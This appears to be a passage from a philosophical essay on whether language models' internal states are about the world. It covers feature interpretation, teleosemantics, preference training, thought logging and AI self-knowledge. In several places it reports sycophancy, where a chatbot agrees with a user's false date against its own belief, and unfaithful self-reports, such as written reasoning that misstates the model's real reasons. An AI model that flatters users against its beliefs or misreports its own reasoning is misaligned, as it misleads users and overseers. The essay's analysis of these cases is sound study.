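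Researchers call such a pattern a "feature", but they also call the bridge a feature of the input. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend keeping the two apart as vehicle and content. Call the vehicle B. Even identifying B involves some choice, because the usual method divides the same activity into a few broad patterns or many narrow ones, depending on its settings. There are at least three candidates for B's content:

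- the Golden Gate Bridge
- descriptions and pictures of the bridge
- tokens that are likely to come next, such as "San" and "Francisco"

The last of these is the least plausible, because different tokens follow the bridge's name in Japanese and in English, yet B appears in both. The "spider" state in Claude likewise led to the answer "8" in a text where the word "spider" never appeared. But descriptions and pictures were present every time B appeared, so they are harder to rule out.

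### What causes the state

Causal theorists look for the content among a state's causes. In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed that a state carries the information that something is the case only if, given the state, it is certain to be the case. Suppose B appeared 1,000 times during training, 970 times because of the Golden Gate Bridge and 30 times because of the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, which is also a red suspension bridge. Then:

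P(Golden Gate | B) = 970 ÷ 1,000 = 0.97

P(Golden Gate or 25 de Abril | B) = 1

By Dretske's standard, B carries only the information that the photograph shows one bridge or the other. This is the disjunction problem again, since B could never be wrong about a photograph of the Lisbon bridge.

Dretske proposed that a learning period fixes the content, so that later confusions count as errors. Fodor objected that no sharp line separates learning from later use, and that a pupil might have responded to a look-alike during the lessons if one had been present. A network does have a sharp line, since engineers stop adjusting its weights at a definite time, but that doesn't help here because the Lisbon bridge was already causing B during training.

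On Fodor's own theory, B is about the Golden Gate Bridge if the Lisbon bridge causes B only because the Golden Gate Bridge does, and not the other way round. This gives the right result for the two bridges, because the model could learn to tell them apart and still respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, but it would never have responded to the Lisbon bridge if it hadn't responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

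The theory does less well with words. If people had used the name "Golden Gate Bridge" for some other bridge, the name would still cause B in a network with these weights, but the bridge in San Francisco would not cause B through that name. If the name stopped causing B, the bridge couldn't cause B through it either. The bridge's link to B therefore depends on the name's link, but not the reverse, so B seems to be about the name. A defender can reply that the bridge causes B by many routes, including Japanese text and photographs, that B would survive the loss of any one of them, and that the bridge is what they all have in common. But a long disjunction of names and pictures would also cover all the routes, so B could be about that disjunction instead, unless we can show that the list has no end.

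There is a general reason why causal theories tend to favour text. Let W be the facts about the bridge, T the input to a trained network and A its activations. If W affects A only through T, then:

I(W; A) ≤ I(T; A)

Mutual information measures how much we learn about one variable by observing another. A network's activations can't carry more information about a bridge than about the text or picture of the bridge that the network is processing. So if a state represents whatever it carries the most information about, a model's states will tend to represent its input. But a person's brain states also can't carry more information about a dog than about the dog's image on the retina, so the same theory would imply that people think about their retinas. This is a better reason to reject the theory than to conclude that models represent only text.

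### Decoding a map

On structural theories, B might be about the bridge because of its place in a larger pattern that matches the layout of the world. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for such a pattern in the Llama 2 language models. They ran the models on the names of tens of thousands of places and fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates coordinates from activations:

(latitude, longitude) = Mh + b

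Here h is the vector of activations for the last token of the name, and fitting sets the values in M and b. In the largest model, the probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world that it hadn't been fitted to. It did much worse at locating places within New York City.

The test on new places matters because the largest model has 8,192 activations per token at each layer. A probe with that many numbers to adjust could fit 1,000 places perfectly even with made-up coordinates. Success on new places shows that the activations contain geographical information in a regular form.

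Even if a probe can predict a place's latitude from a model's internal states, the model may not use that information. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but nothing in the tree uses it. A probe can also construct a variable that the network never computes. If a model has one state for a place's country and another for its climate, the probe might combine them into a good estimate of latitude, although no later layer does so.

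The match with geography does not show that the map is about places, because Newman's objection applies here too. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore hold that a correspondence can contribute to content only alongside causes and history. People also often mention neighbouring places together, so a map of the world may equally be a map of which places people mention together.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) make a similar objection to Huh and colleagues' hypothesis that large networks converge on one picture of reality. They cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that accidental correlations become more common as networks grow. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the reported convergence disappeared, although more local similarities remained.

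### Changing the state

Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by altering its states, as with "spider" and "ant". Millière and Buckner describe a 2022 experiment in which Karim Lasri and colleagues altered a model's activations to erase information about whether nouns were singular or plural. The model then became worse at choosing verbs that agreed with their subjects, as "are" does in "The keys to the cabinet are". This shows that the model had been using the information, although here it was information about language.

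Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) ran a more ambitious test with the board game Othello. They trained a small network to predict moves from written records of games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Their probe identified the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. They then altered the activations so that the probe's output would show a different disc on one square, and checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. On average, its predictions contained 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked even for positions that can't arise in a legal game, which the network couldn't have memorised.

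Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network's states distinguish "mine" and "theirs" more directly than black and white. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may not, in general, match human concepts, because training puts it under unusual pressures. B might then pick out something that nearly matches our concept of the Golden Gate Bridge but has no name in English.

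More recent results are mixed. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the law implied by its answers made no physical sense. They also found that networks trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. So when a network learns something new, it may rely mainly on which tokens can come next, even if it has states for individual squares.

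Some states are plainly about text. In 2025 Gurnee and others at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. They found states that track the number of characters in the line so far, and interfering with those states changed the model's predictions of line breaks. So we shouldn't assume that all of a model's states are about the world beyond the text.

In experiments on Claude from 2026, replacing the internal state for one country with the state for another changed several answers. Researchers could test B in the same way, by replacing it with the state for the Lisbon bridge and asking which city the bridge is in, which water it crosses and when it opened. If the answers became Lisbon, the Tagus and 1966, the model would be using B to distinguish one bridge from the other. But the result would be the same if B represented what people write about the Golden Gate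 Bridge rather than the bridge itself. To decide which of the two B represents, we need to know what B is for.

### Selection by training

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on what it was selected or trained to do. In Ruth Millikan's version, developed in the 1980s, content depends on how the rest of the system uses the state. When a certain state occurs in a frog's brain, the frog snaps its tongue. Over the history of frogs, snapping helped only when food was in front of them, so the state represents food, even when a frog snaps at a pellet of lead. The condition that explains past successes determines the content, and the state is wrong when that condition isn't met.

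Language models have no such evolutionary history, but Nicholas Shea (2018) allows that learning and design can also give inner states functions. On his account, training is a kind of selection. The algorithm strengthens an inner state's influence when that reduces the model's errors, so the state persists because it helped reduce them.

B's contribution depends on what counted as an error in training. Suppose a training text is a novel in which the Golden Gate Bridge opens in 1950. The real bridge opened in 1937, but training favours "1950" when the model predicts the next token in the novel. Pretraining favours the text whenever the text and the world disagree. Someone who thinks B is about the bridge can reply that such cases are rare, and that tracking one bridge may be the most efficient way to predict what thousands of writers say about it. Most of B's history fits both the view that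 B represents the bridge and the view that it represents what texts say about the bridge.

### The vector grounding argument

Coelho Mollo and Millière use teleosemantics to argue that language models can have states about the world. They first separate five things that researchers call "grounding":

- **Referential grounding** connects a representation with the thing in the world that it is about.
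- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it with perceptual or motor representations, such as an image of the bridge's towers.
- **Relational grounding** connects it with other words or concepts, through inference or patterns of use.
- **Communicative grounding** is the process by which speakers make sure they understand each other.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects it with stored information, such as an entry in a database.

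Harnad thought sensory connections would solve the problem he illustrated with a Chinese dictionary, in which symbols are defined only by other symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that an image inside the system is another representation, so we must still ask what makes it an image *of* the bridge. The same question arises for a database entry. Speakers also need representations that are already about something before they can agree on an interpretation. So only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, although relational grounding may be enough for words such as "and".

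Their argument has two requirements, which they take from mainstream theories of representation:

1. A state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of doing so.
2. Some of a language model's states carry information about things in the world.
3. Training has given some of these states the function of carrying that information.
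4. Therefore, some of a language model's states are about things in the world.

They support the second line by pointing out that people shaped the training text through their dealings with the world. Even word order can reflect the order of events, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered". The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection with enriched uranium, which they know only from what others say. It doesn't follow that their thoughts need an interpreter to be about uranium.

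The third line is the harder one. The model's immediate task is to predict the next token, which by itself has nothing to do with bridges. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if people rank answers by factual accuracy in further training, it favours states whose function is to help the model produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. They are more tentative about pretraining, which they think can give states such functions in limited domains like board games. The Othello network had to keep track of the board because the board determines which moves are legal. But a game consists of its moves, so a correct record can't disagree with the game in the way the novel disagrees with the history of the bridge. The Othello result therefore gives only weak support for the same conclusion about B.

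Jumbly Grindrod objects that training on human preferences is a marginal procedure, and that it would be odd if it determined whether a model has content. Pretrained models are impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness and content are separate matters, since simple organisms have states with content and a complex system might have none. Their reply seems right but incomplete. A short period of training could add a standard of correctness that the model lacked, but only if that standard really is truth.

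### What the raters reward

In one common method, direct preference optimisation, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y₁|x) ÷ π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) ÷ π₀(y₂|x))])

Here x is the question, y₁ is the answer the raters preferred and y₂ is the one they rejected. π is the probability the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave that answer before this training. The constant β sets how strongly the comparison counts, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as y₁ becomes more probable and y₂ less probable.

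The bridge can affect this formula only through which answer people prefer. A rater may confuse the year the bridge opened, 1937, with the year construction began, 1933. If she prefers "1933", training favours the false answer just as strongly as it would have favoured the true one. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken view to a correct one, and that training on preferences can encourage models to agree with users.

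Cojocariu (2026) makes a related objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that feed and flee, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language. In his view, the model's only connection with the world derives from that of the raters.

Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept the borrowing, since content that needs no interpreter can still come from other people. But Cojocariu's comparison with animals raises a further problem. A frog that snaps at a fly gets fed because the fly is food, whatever anyone thinks, but a model succeeds in this training if the raters approve, whether or not its answer is true. If past successes determine content, the best candidate for B's content may be *the bridge as the raters believe it to be*.

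The argument from further training is supposed to explain how a model's states come to be about the world in the first place, so it can't assume that they already are. This makes the model different from a schoolboy whose marks also depend on what his teacher accepts. We take him to be thinking about the bridge rather than her opinions, but he presumably had thoughts about bridges before he met her. The argument works best when raters check the model's answers carefully, because their approval then depends almost entirely on whether the answers are true. Even so, approval and truth fit the training history almost equally well, much as plus and quus both fit Jones's past sums.

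Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers worry too much about this sort of determinacy, because theories of content are scientific theories and should be judged by what they explain. Their reply is fair when the choice between two contents makes no difference to any explanation. But here the choice determines whether the model is wrong when it follows a mistaken rater, and explaining error was one of the reasons for adopting teleosemantics.

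### Pictures and robots

CLIP, a network from 2021, learned to match photographs with the captions people had given them. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states are about the world, despite its access to images, because training favoured whatever helped it find the caption a photograph came with. If someone posted a photograph of the Lisbon bridge with the caption "Golden Gate Bridge", matching the two counted as a success. Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that giving a model a body is enough to make its states about the world. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a robot, but the model's weights stay the same whether the robot succeeds or fails.

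| Training | What counts as success | What it favours when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Matching the next token | The text over the facts |
| Ranking by people | Winning the comparison | The raters' beliefs over the facts |
| Matching pictures with captions | Finding the original caption | The caption over the scene |
| Automatic tests of computer code | Passing the tests | The tests over the programmer's opinion |
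| Robot learning from its own attempts | Completing the task | The outcome over anyone's description |

The case in the last row is the most similar to the frog's. Coelho Mollo and Millière think recent models that combine vision, language and action, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are the most interesting cases, since some of their states persist because they help produce a certain result.

However, the details of the training matter. RT-2, an earlier robot model, learned its robot skills by imitating human demonstrations. Its training rewarded it for predicting the demonstrator's action, not for moving the cup, which is closer to predicting text than it looks. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π\*0.6 also learned from the successes and failures of its own attempts at tasks such as making espresso. If it closes its gripper where there is no cup, the attempt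 fails regardless of what anyone thinks.

A robot of this kind is a much better candidate for representing cups than a text-trained model is. But its state about the Golden Gate Bridge is no more likely to represent the bridge itself, because making coffee never depends on where the bridge is. Teleosemantics assigns content to each state separately, so a single system may have one state that represents cups and another that represents only what people write about bridges. A self-driving car that learned from its own trips across the bridge would be more likely to have a version of B that represents the bridge itself.

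Wojciech Kryszak, a reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of their paper, objects that engineers also tune the states of a simple industrial controller to guide successful behaviour. A teleosemanticist can agree that such a controller represents, for example, a boiler's temperature, because content doesn't require a mind.

### Weights without a history

If content depends on history, the inner states of a perfect duplicate with no history have no content. Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson did, but evolution and learning never shaped him. A theory like Millikan's therefore implies that his inner states aren't yet about anything, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

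Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a software equivalent. Engineers normally start training from random weights, which could, by an extraordinary coincidence, be identical to those of a fully trained model. The chance is negligible, since the number of possible settings for a billion 16-bit weights has about 4.8 billion digits. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the chance model's states would have no content. The model would give the same answer about the bridge as the trained one, but nothing would make that answer correct or incorrect for the model itself.

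In another of their cases, a model is only pretrained but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that also learned from human preferences. On their view, it has only the content that pretraining can provide. Two files could then be identical in every bit while B is about the bridge in only one of them.

A copied model file differs from Swampman because its weights depend on the original's training. If training had gone differently, the copy would have different weights too. Millikan's theory allows functions to be inherited this way, since a frog's eye also gets its function from the earlier eyes it was indirectly copied from. So the copies of a model that a company runs on thousands of computers are not Swampmen, because they inherit any functions the original has.

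As Landau and Keren explain, Shea thinks that Swampman's states would acquire content once he began to learn from his successes and failures. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn in this way. But suppose that engineers discovered the chance model, checked its answers about bridges and kept it because the answers were accurate. B would then persist partly because of its relation to the Golden Gate Bridge, and on a liberal version of the theory this may be enough to give it content. It would be strange, though, if the engineers' decision to keep the model made B about the bridge. A conceptual-role theorist who relies on short-arm roles avoids this result, because the chance model has the same roles from the start. Her difficulty is that those roles are also compatible with B being about a bridge on Twin Earth.

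### A body after the simulation

Putnam's best-known case of a mind cut off from the world is the brain in a vat. He imagines that a computer has always fed a brain the signals it would receive from an ordinary body. To prevent the brain from borrowing reference from whoever built the machine, he supposes that nobody did and that the whole arrangement exists by chance. He then argues:

1. A thinker can refer to vats only if she has the right kind of causal connection with them.
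2. The brain has no such connection with vats, only with the computer's signals.
3. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it isn't thinking about vats of the kind it is in.
4. Therefore, the brain's thought isn't the true thought that it is in such a vat.

An agent trained entirely in simulation is in a similar position until engineers give it a body. In 2019 OpenAI trained neural networks in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, then ran them on a real hand. The system completed 60% of attempts when the cube needed 15 rotations and 20% when it needed 26. Suppose one of the system's states, C, tracks how far a face of the cube has turned. During training, C responded only to numbers in the simulator's memory.

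On a strict causal theory, C is about the simulator's numbers. Chalmers holds a similar view of people who have spent their whole lives in a simulation. He thinks their beliefs are mostly true and are about digital objects. But the simulator is no longer running when the real hand turns the real cube. If C is still about those numbers, the hand succeeds without representing anything in front of it, and we can't explain its success by the accuracy of its states.

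The agent also differs from Putnam's brain because people who had handled real cubes designed the simulated cube to behave like one. They varied the cube's size and the friction during training to select strategies that worked across many conditions, and a real cube was close enough to that range for those strategies to work on it. It is therefore reasonable to say that C had the function of tracking a cube's rotation all along, both in the simulator and in the real world. But that function came partly from the designers' purposes, as a thermometer's does.

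After the transfer, C can acquire a function that depends less on anyone's purposes. If the engineers try several trained networks on the real hand and keep the one that drops the cube least often, real cubes have influenced the selection even though no weight has changed. If the network then keeps learning from its successes and failures with the real hand, C's influence will come to depend on how well it tracks the real cube. There may be no exact moment when C stops being about the simulation, just as there is none when an immigrant's "football" stops meaning the game she grew up with.

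## Attributing beliefs and thoughts to AI systems

A robot can have a state that represents a full cup without believing that any cup is full. It might be aiming to fill the cup, or working out what would happen if the cup were full. To show that a system believes that p, we have to show both that one of its states has the content p and that this state works as a belief. Theories of content such as teleosemantics address only the first requirement.

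### What makes a state a belief

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker an influential definition that ties belief to desire and action. Someone believes that p if she is inclined to do what would satisfy her desires if p and her other beliefs were true. She desires that p if she is inclined to do what would make p true if her beliefs were true. So a robot that wants a dry floor and believes the cup is full will carry the cup slowly.

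Each definition mentions the other attitude, so a single action seldom reveals what a system believes. The robot might instead be carrying the cup slowly because it believes the cup is empty and wants to save its battery. If it then stops to pour out some coffee, this second explanation becomes much less plausible. Neither definition mentions consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* argues that systems built around a language model can have beliefs on almost every theory of belief it considers.

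Other tests look inside the system. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 that an internal state is belief-like only if it tracks the truth, is consistent with the system's other such states, guides its outputs, and can be decoded by the same method whatever the subject. Existing methods fail this standard. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones on the negations of those statements, the probes did worse than chance. A probe that had found what the model takes to be true should have labelled "Madrid is the capital of Spain" true and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" false. These probes may have detected a feature that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind common on Wikipedia.

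A belief should also respond to evidence. Suppose two people expect a coin to land heads 70% of the time, one after watching a thousand tosses and the other after watching ten. They make the same prediction, but a run of tails should change the second person's mind sooner. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes a belief's content, which is the prediction, from its weight, which is how many new observations the prediction counts for. The researchers gave models a prediction by adding a vector to their activations. In the two models with eight billion parameters, sixteen new observations undid the prediction, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. The vector had given these models the same content as a record of past outcomes would, but without the weight. A researcher can therefore make a model give the right answer without giving it a state that works like a belief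 formed from evidence.

### Logging a system's attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes tracking contents and attitudes together. A "thought logging" system would take a description of an AI system's computations and produce a running list of its attitudes. During a chess game, the log might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

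A list of a system's active concepts would not show which propositions it represents or what attitudes it has towards them. If its concepts of killing and of humans are both active, it may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. If it represents a war, it may believe that a war has begun or have the goal of starting one. A full list of attitudes is impossible, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the most significant attitudes, or only those that are active at the time, which he calls occurrent. Attitudes that are not active are dispositional, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He thinks a network's activations encode its occurrent attitudes and its weights encode its dispositional ones.

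Chalmers presents thought logging as a long-term project, but present methods supply parts of such a log. The technique that found the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude can list active concepts but cannot show how they combine into propositions. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) trained probes that could combine a name with a country to recover, for example, that Greg lives in Italy, but only for kinds of fact the researchers had chosen in advance. A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences and sometimes mentions goals, but it often misstates why the model gave its answer.

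Chalmers also wants to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat in some sense represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70, and he counts such states as "generalized" propositional attitudes. This makes logging possible for almost any system with representations and goals, but it also means that a successful log wouldn't show that the system has beliefs in the sense that people do.

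Chalmers gives three answers to the objection that externalism makes logging difficult. The logger could receive facts about the system's environment as well as its computations. It could record only narrow content, which he thinks all mental states have alongside their wide content. Or it could use environmental facts where they are available and otherwise replace words like "water" with descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". He thinks this substitution would usually lose little explanatory power.

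The twin models show that some such answer is necessary. They share their weights w and, given the same prompt, their activations a, so a logger that uses only these must write the same log for both. If their wide contents differ, an entry about H₂O or XYZ will be wrong about one of them. To record wide content correctly, the logger L needs a third input, e, for facts outside the network:

log = L(w, a, e)

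Handing the interpreter the training texts wouldn't help, because these match character for character. What she needs depends on which theory of content is right:

| If content depends on | The interpreter also needs to know |
|---|---|
| How a word reached the model | Who wrote the training texts, and what they were writing about |
| How experts use the word | Which samples the planet's chemists would accept as "water" |
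| What training selected | What counted as success, and which facts made outputs succeed |
| The system's present surroundings | What its cameras and other sensors are pointed at |

Interpreters have little practical difficulty telling what "water" refers to in a language model, since people on Earth wrote the texts it learned from. Names are harder. If Ana's prompt says only "Gödel is asleep", an interpreter who sees only the prompt and the network can't tell whether to record a belief about the logician or about a tortoise with the same name. Using a description instead of the word doesn't always solve the problem. "The clear liquid around here" may attribute too much to a model trained only on text, which might have only the concept of whatever certain writers call "water".

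### Whether wide content explains anything

If the twin models produce the same outputs for the same internal reasons, one may wonder why anyone should record the difference between them. Block's example of a busload of tourists raised the same doubt about people, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar objection to Fodor and McGinn. A perfect counterfeit coin works a vending machine as well as a genuine one, so we can explain what the machine does without considering where the coin came from.

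An externalist can reply that we often care whether an action succeeds, which depends on the world. Suppose that each of the twin models, whose training texts contain no chemistry, guesses that an electric current will release hydrogen from water. A user on Earth tries it and gets hydrogen, but a user on Twin Earth gets none, because XYZ contains no hydrogen. The models' internal states are the same, so they can't explain why only one user succeeds. But only the Earth model's guess is true, and that does seem to explain it.

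However, the liquid in each user's beaker explains the result just as well. We can separate the two explanations by sending the Earth model to Twin Earth. If Putnam is right, its word "water" still refers to H₂O when it arrives, so its guess is still true, but anyone there who acts on it will fail. The outcome depends on the liquid, not on what the model's state is about, so the objection stands for a single success or failure.

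The reply works better for patterns of success. The Earth model gives thousands of correct answers about how H₂O tastes, freezes and flows, and this would be an extraordinary coincidence if people familiar with H₂O hadn't written its training texts. If water on Earth had frozen at 10 °C, they would have written that, and the Earth model would now give a different answer, while its twin's answer would be the same. The model's relation to H₂O therefore helps explain why its weights are as they are, even though that relation plays no part in computing the next token.

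Some externalists have argued that relations to distant objects can affect behaviour indirectly. Fodor and Chalmers answer that such relations are typically conceptual rather than causal. Being a widow, for example, consists partly in someone else's death, but it isn't an additional cause inside the widow. This answer is less convincing for a trained model, whose relation to water consists largely of a causal history. A critic could still say that the history fully explains the model's behaviour and that calling it content adds nothing. But someone deciding when to rely on the model has to know which liquid its answers are reliable about, even though an engineer who only wants to predict the next token doesn't.

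### Beliefs as the best interpretation

Davidson, Lewis and Dennett hold a view called interpretivism, on which a system has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of it attributes to it. The best interpretation is roughly the one that makes the system's behaviour most reasonable. Davidson restricted the interpreter to facts about behaviour. Lewis imagined knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and having to work out from those facts what he believes, wants and means. Chalmers points out that engineers have nearly all of this physical information about a neural network, though nobody has anything like it about a human brain.

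The view can apply to chatbots without any theory of what individual activations represent. According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever argued in 2025 that we ordinarily and reliably recognise when people answer questions, and that we recognise when chatbots do too. Answering makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies us in saying that ChatGPT answered also justifies us in attributing beliefs and intentions to it. Given this argument, a sceptic can't consistently accept that ChatGPT literally answers while denying that it has any beliefs. She will say instead that it only produces what would be an answer if a person had written it.

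In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether it is useful to attribute beliefs to a model. They infer a hidden belief from the model's behaviour and check how well it predicts the model's outputs. They find that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that beliefs inferred this way generally predict the outputs of more capable models better.

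Inconsistent answers make interpretation harder. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells one user that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, but agrees with another who says she is sure it was 1933. We could interpret this in at least three ways:

1. The chatbot believes that the bridge opened in 1937, but wants to please the second user.
2. It has no settled belief about the date.
3. It believed 1937 in one conversation and 1933 in the other, because the second user's confidence counted as evidence.

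Each interpretation makes some sense of both answers. An interpreter normally chooses between interpretations by looking at more behaviour, but if the answers keep changing with the wording, more behaviour may only add more interpretations. Chalmers would treat such cases like what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where a person neither quite believes something nor quite fails to. Chalmers adds that people also give many wrong answers, and that models answer many other questions consistently.

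Even a single prompt can produce conflicting evidence about what a model believes. *Same Answer, Different Future* measured a model's prediction both by letting it continue a sequence and by asking it for an estimate. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a record of past outcomes changed the continuation but hardly changed the estimate. The estimate did change when the model was told the rate. The two measurements therefore suggest different answers about what such a model believes the rate to be.

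A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, uses the possibility of rival interpretations against thought logging:

1. On interpretivism, a system's attitudes are those that best rationalise its behaviour and internal organisation.
2. Several incompatible sets of attitudes may do this equally well.
3. If so, no unique sequence of attitudes exists for a log to record.
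4. Therefore, what the log contains may depend on the interpreter's choices.

Quine and Davidson made the second argument about people, so it gives us no reason to think that machines are worse off in principle. It also doesn't show that every apparent tie between interpretations is real. In the case of the bridge, researchers could check whether the chatbot's state for 1937 is active while it agrees with the second user, and whether suppressing a state associated with flattery makes it answer "1937". Positive results would favour the first interpretation. But these experiments wouldn't rule out Putnam's permutations, which preserve all the relations among internal states.

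Some ties between interpretations might be harmless, as when one thermometer shows Celsius and another Fahrenheit. The tie between the three interpretations of the chatbot matters, because a chatbot that flatters people against its own belief needs a different remedy from one that is too easily persuaded. According to the abstract, we must either give up interpretivism or find stricter constraints that select one set of attitudes. A log could also list several candidates and the evidence that would decide between them. This would be less than Chalmers hopes for but still useful.

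### Contents that people lack

An interpreter may also fail because she has no concepts that match the system's. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where people have begun to die younger. Nobody knows why, so researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else. The system identifies one crucial factor, and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of it. The factor may be a known parasite, or it may cut across our categories of disease, weather and behaviour, so that no word or description in our language picks it out.

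In this case we at least know that the system is sorting things into a category. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a system that draws maps and keeps redesigning its own methods, until a single symbol combines spatial, temporal and political relations in a way nobody can read. In their view, we can't assume that we understand a system just because its outputs are in English. If a system prints "Lucie is high risk", that doesn't by itself show that the output means that Lucie is high risk.

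A follower of Davidson might reply that if we can't translate something, we have no reason to regard it as content. Cappelen and Dever answer that we could recognise that a system is classifying things intelligently and still find that none of our categories match its own. They add that the methods of interpretation are meant to identify beliefs and desires, which AI systems may lack even if their outputs have content. This second answer is awkward for interpretivists and for anyone who wants to log a system's attitudes, because the system would then have contents but nothing that works as a belief.

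They suggest two ways of communicating with such a system. One is to find contents of our own that correspond to its contents without being the same. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so their contents differ, but a listener who treats one as the other will usually understand well enough. The other way is to acquire the new concept. We could introduce a word for whatever the system sorts into its category, and defer to the system as people defer to jewellers about gold. We could then use the word before we understood what the instances have in common.

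The examples show that alien content is possible, but they don't show that current models have any. Language models learn from human writing, which is a strong reason to expect them to sort things much as people do. The Othello network's distinction between "mine" and "theirs" surprised researchers who had been looking for black and white, but it was easy to translate once they found it. Alien content is more likely in systems that learn from measurements nobody has described. Chalmers allows for such content by suggesting that a log might need new notation for propositions that our language can't express.

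### Knowing what one is thinking

If someone else needs facts about the environment to discover what a thinker's states are about, the thinker may seem to need them too. Adam, Burge's Earthling, can apparently know without any research that he is thinking about water. But he would notice no difference by reflecting if he were thinking about XYZ instead.

Burge replies that Adam can't get this wrong, because his thought about his own thought includes the thought it is about:

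1. When Adam thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", he thereby thinks that water is wet.
2. His surroundings and history make the included thought about H₂O.
3. The larger thought takes its content from the included one, so it is also about H₂O.
4. Therefore, what Adam attributes to himself is what he is actually thinking.

By the same reasoning, both of his duplicate's thoughts on Twin Earth are about XYZ. Neither man needs to know which facts determine the content of his thoughts, as long as those facts hold.

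Paul Boghossian objects with a case in which someone moves Adam to Twin Earth while he sleeps. Burge agrees that Adam's thoughts wouldn't change at once, but after enough years there, "water" in his thoughts will refer to XYZ. Adam never notices a change. If he learns that such switches happen and wonders whether he is now thinking about water or XYZ, he can't find out by reflection. Boghossian concludes that either externalism is false or we know our own thoughts less well than we suppose.

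Burge's reply explains why Adam's thought about himself is true in either place. Whether it counts as knowledge depends on whether he must also be able to rule out the alternative. Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens think he needn't be able to tell the two contents apart. Other externalists say Adam can ignore the alternative because such switches don't happen, but Peter Ludlow answers that realistic cases are easy to devise. For instance, a Canadian who moves to Britain may gradually start using "boot" as her neighbours do, without noticing when her thoughts about boots changed.

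Another objection is that externalism would make it too easy to learn about the world:

1. Adam can know without investigation that he is thinking about water.
2. If externalism is true, he can know without investigation that nobody can think about water unless water exists.
3. Therefore, he can know without investigation that water exists.

The conclusion looks absurd, since no one can discover a liquid by reflection. Externalists such as Burge reject the second premise, because people can acquire a concept by hearing others theorise about a thing, and only investigation can show whether that thing exists around them. This reply weakens the externalist's claim about what thinking of water requires. Sarah Sawyer and Bill Brewer instead accept the conclusion, which commits them to a very surprising claim about what reflection can reveal.

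Switches are easy to arrange for a language model. Suppose engineers send the Earth model to Twin Earth and continue its training there on local texts identical, character for character, to those it would have been trained on had it stayed on Earth. Its weights will develop exactly as they would have on Earth. If its word "water" eventually refers to XYZ, that change will make no difference to its weights or activations.

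Burge's argument would protect the model's self-knowledge only if its reports include the states they describe. Adam can't think "I am thinking that water is wet" without thinking that water is wet, but a model can output "I am thinking about water" when its only active states about water are those that produce the sentence. Claude's false account of how it had added two numbers also shows that a model's description of a process may not come from that process. Researchers have to test whether a model's reports depend on the states they describe.

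### Detecting a thought and knowing what it is about

A correct self-report isn't enough to show that a model knows its own thoughts. In 2025, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a follow-up in which a model asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. The model seems to have judged from the style of its own text, which any reader could have done. Temperature is also a setting, not the content of any state, so even a genuine success at identifying it wouldn't have shown that the model knew what it was thinking.

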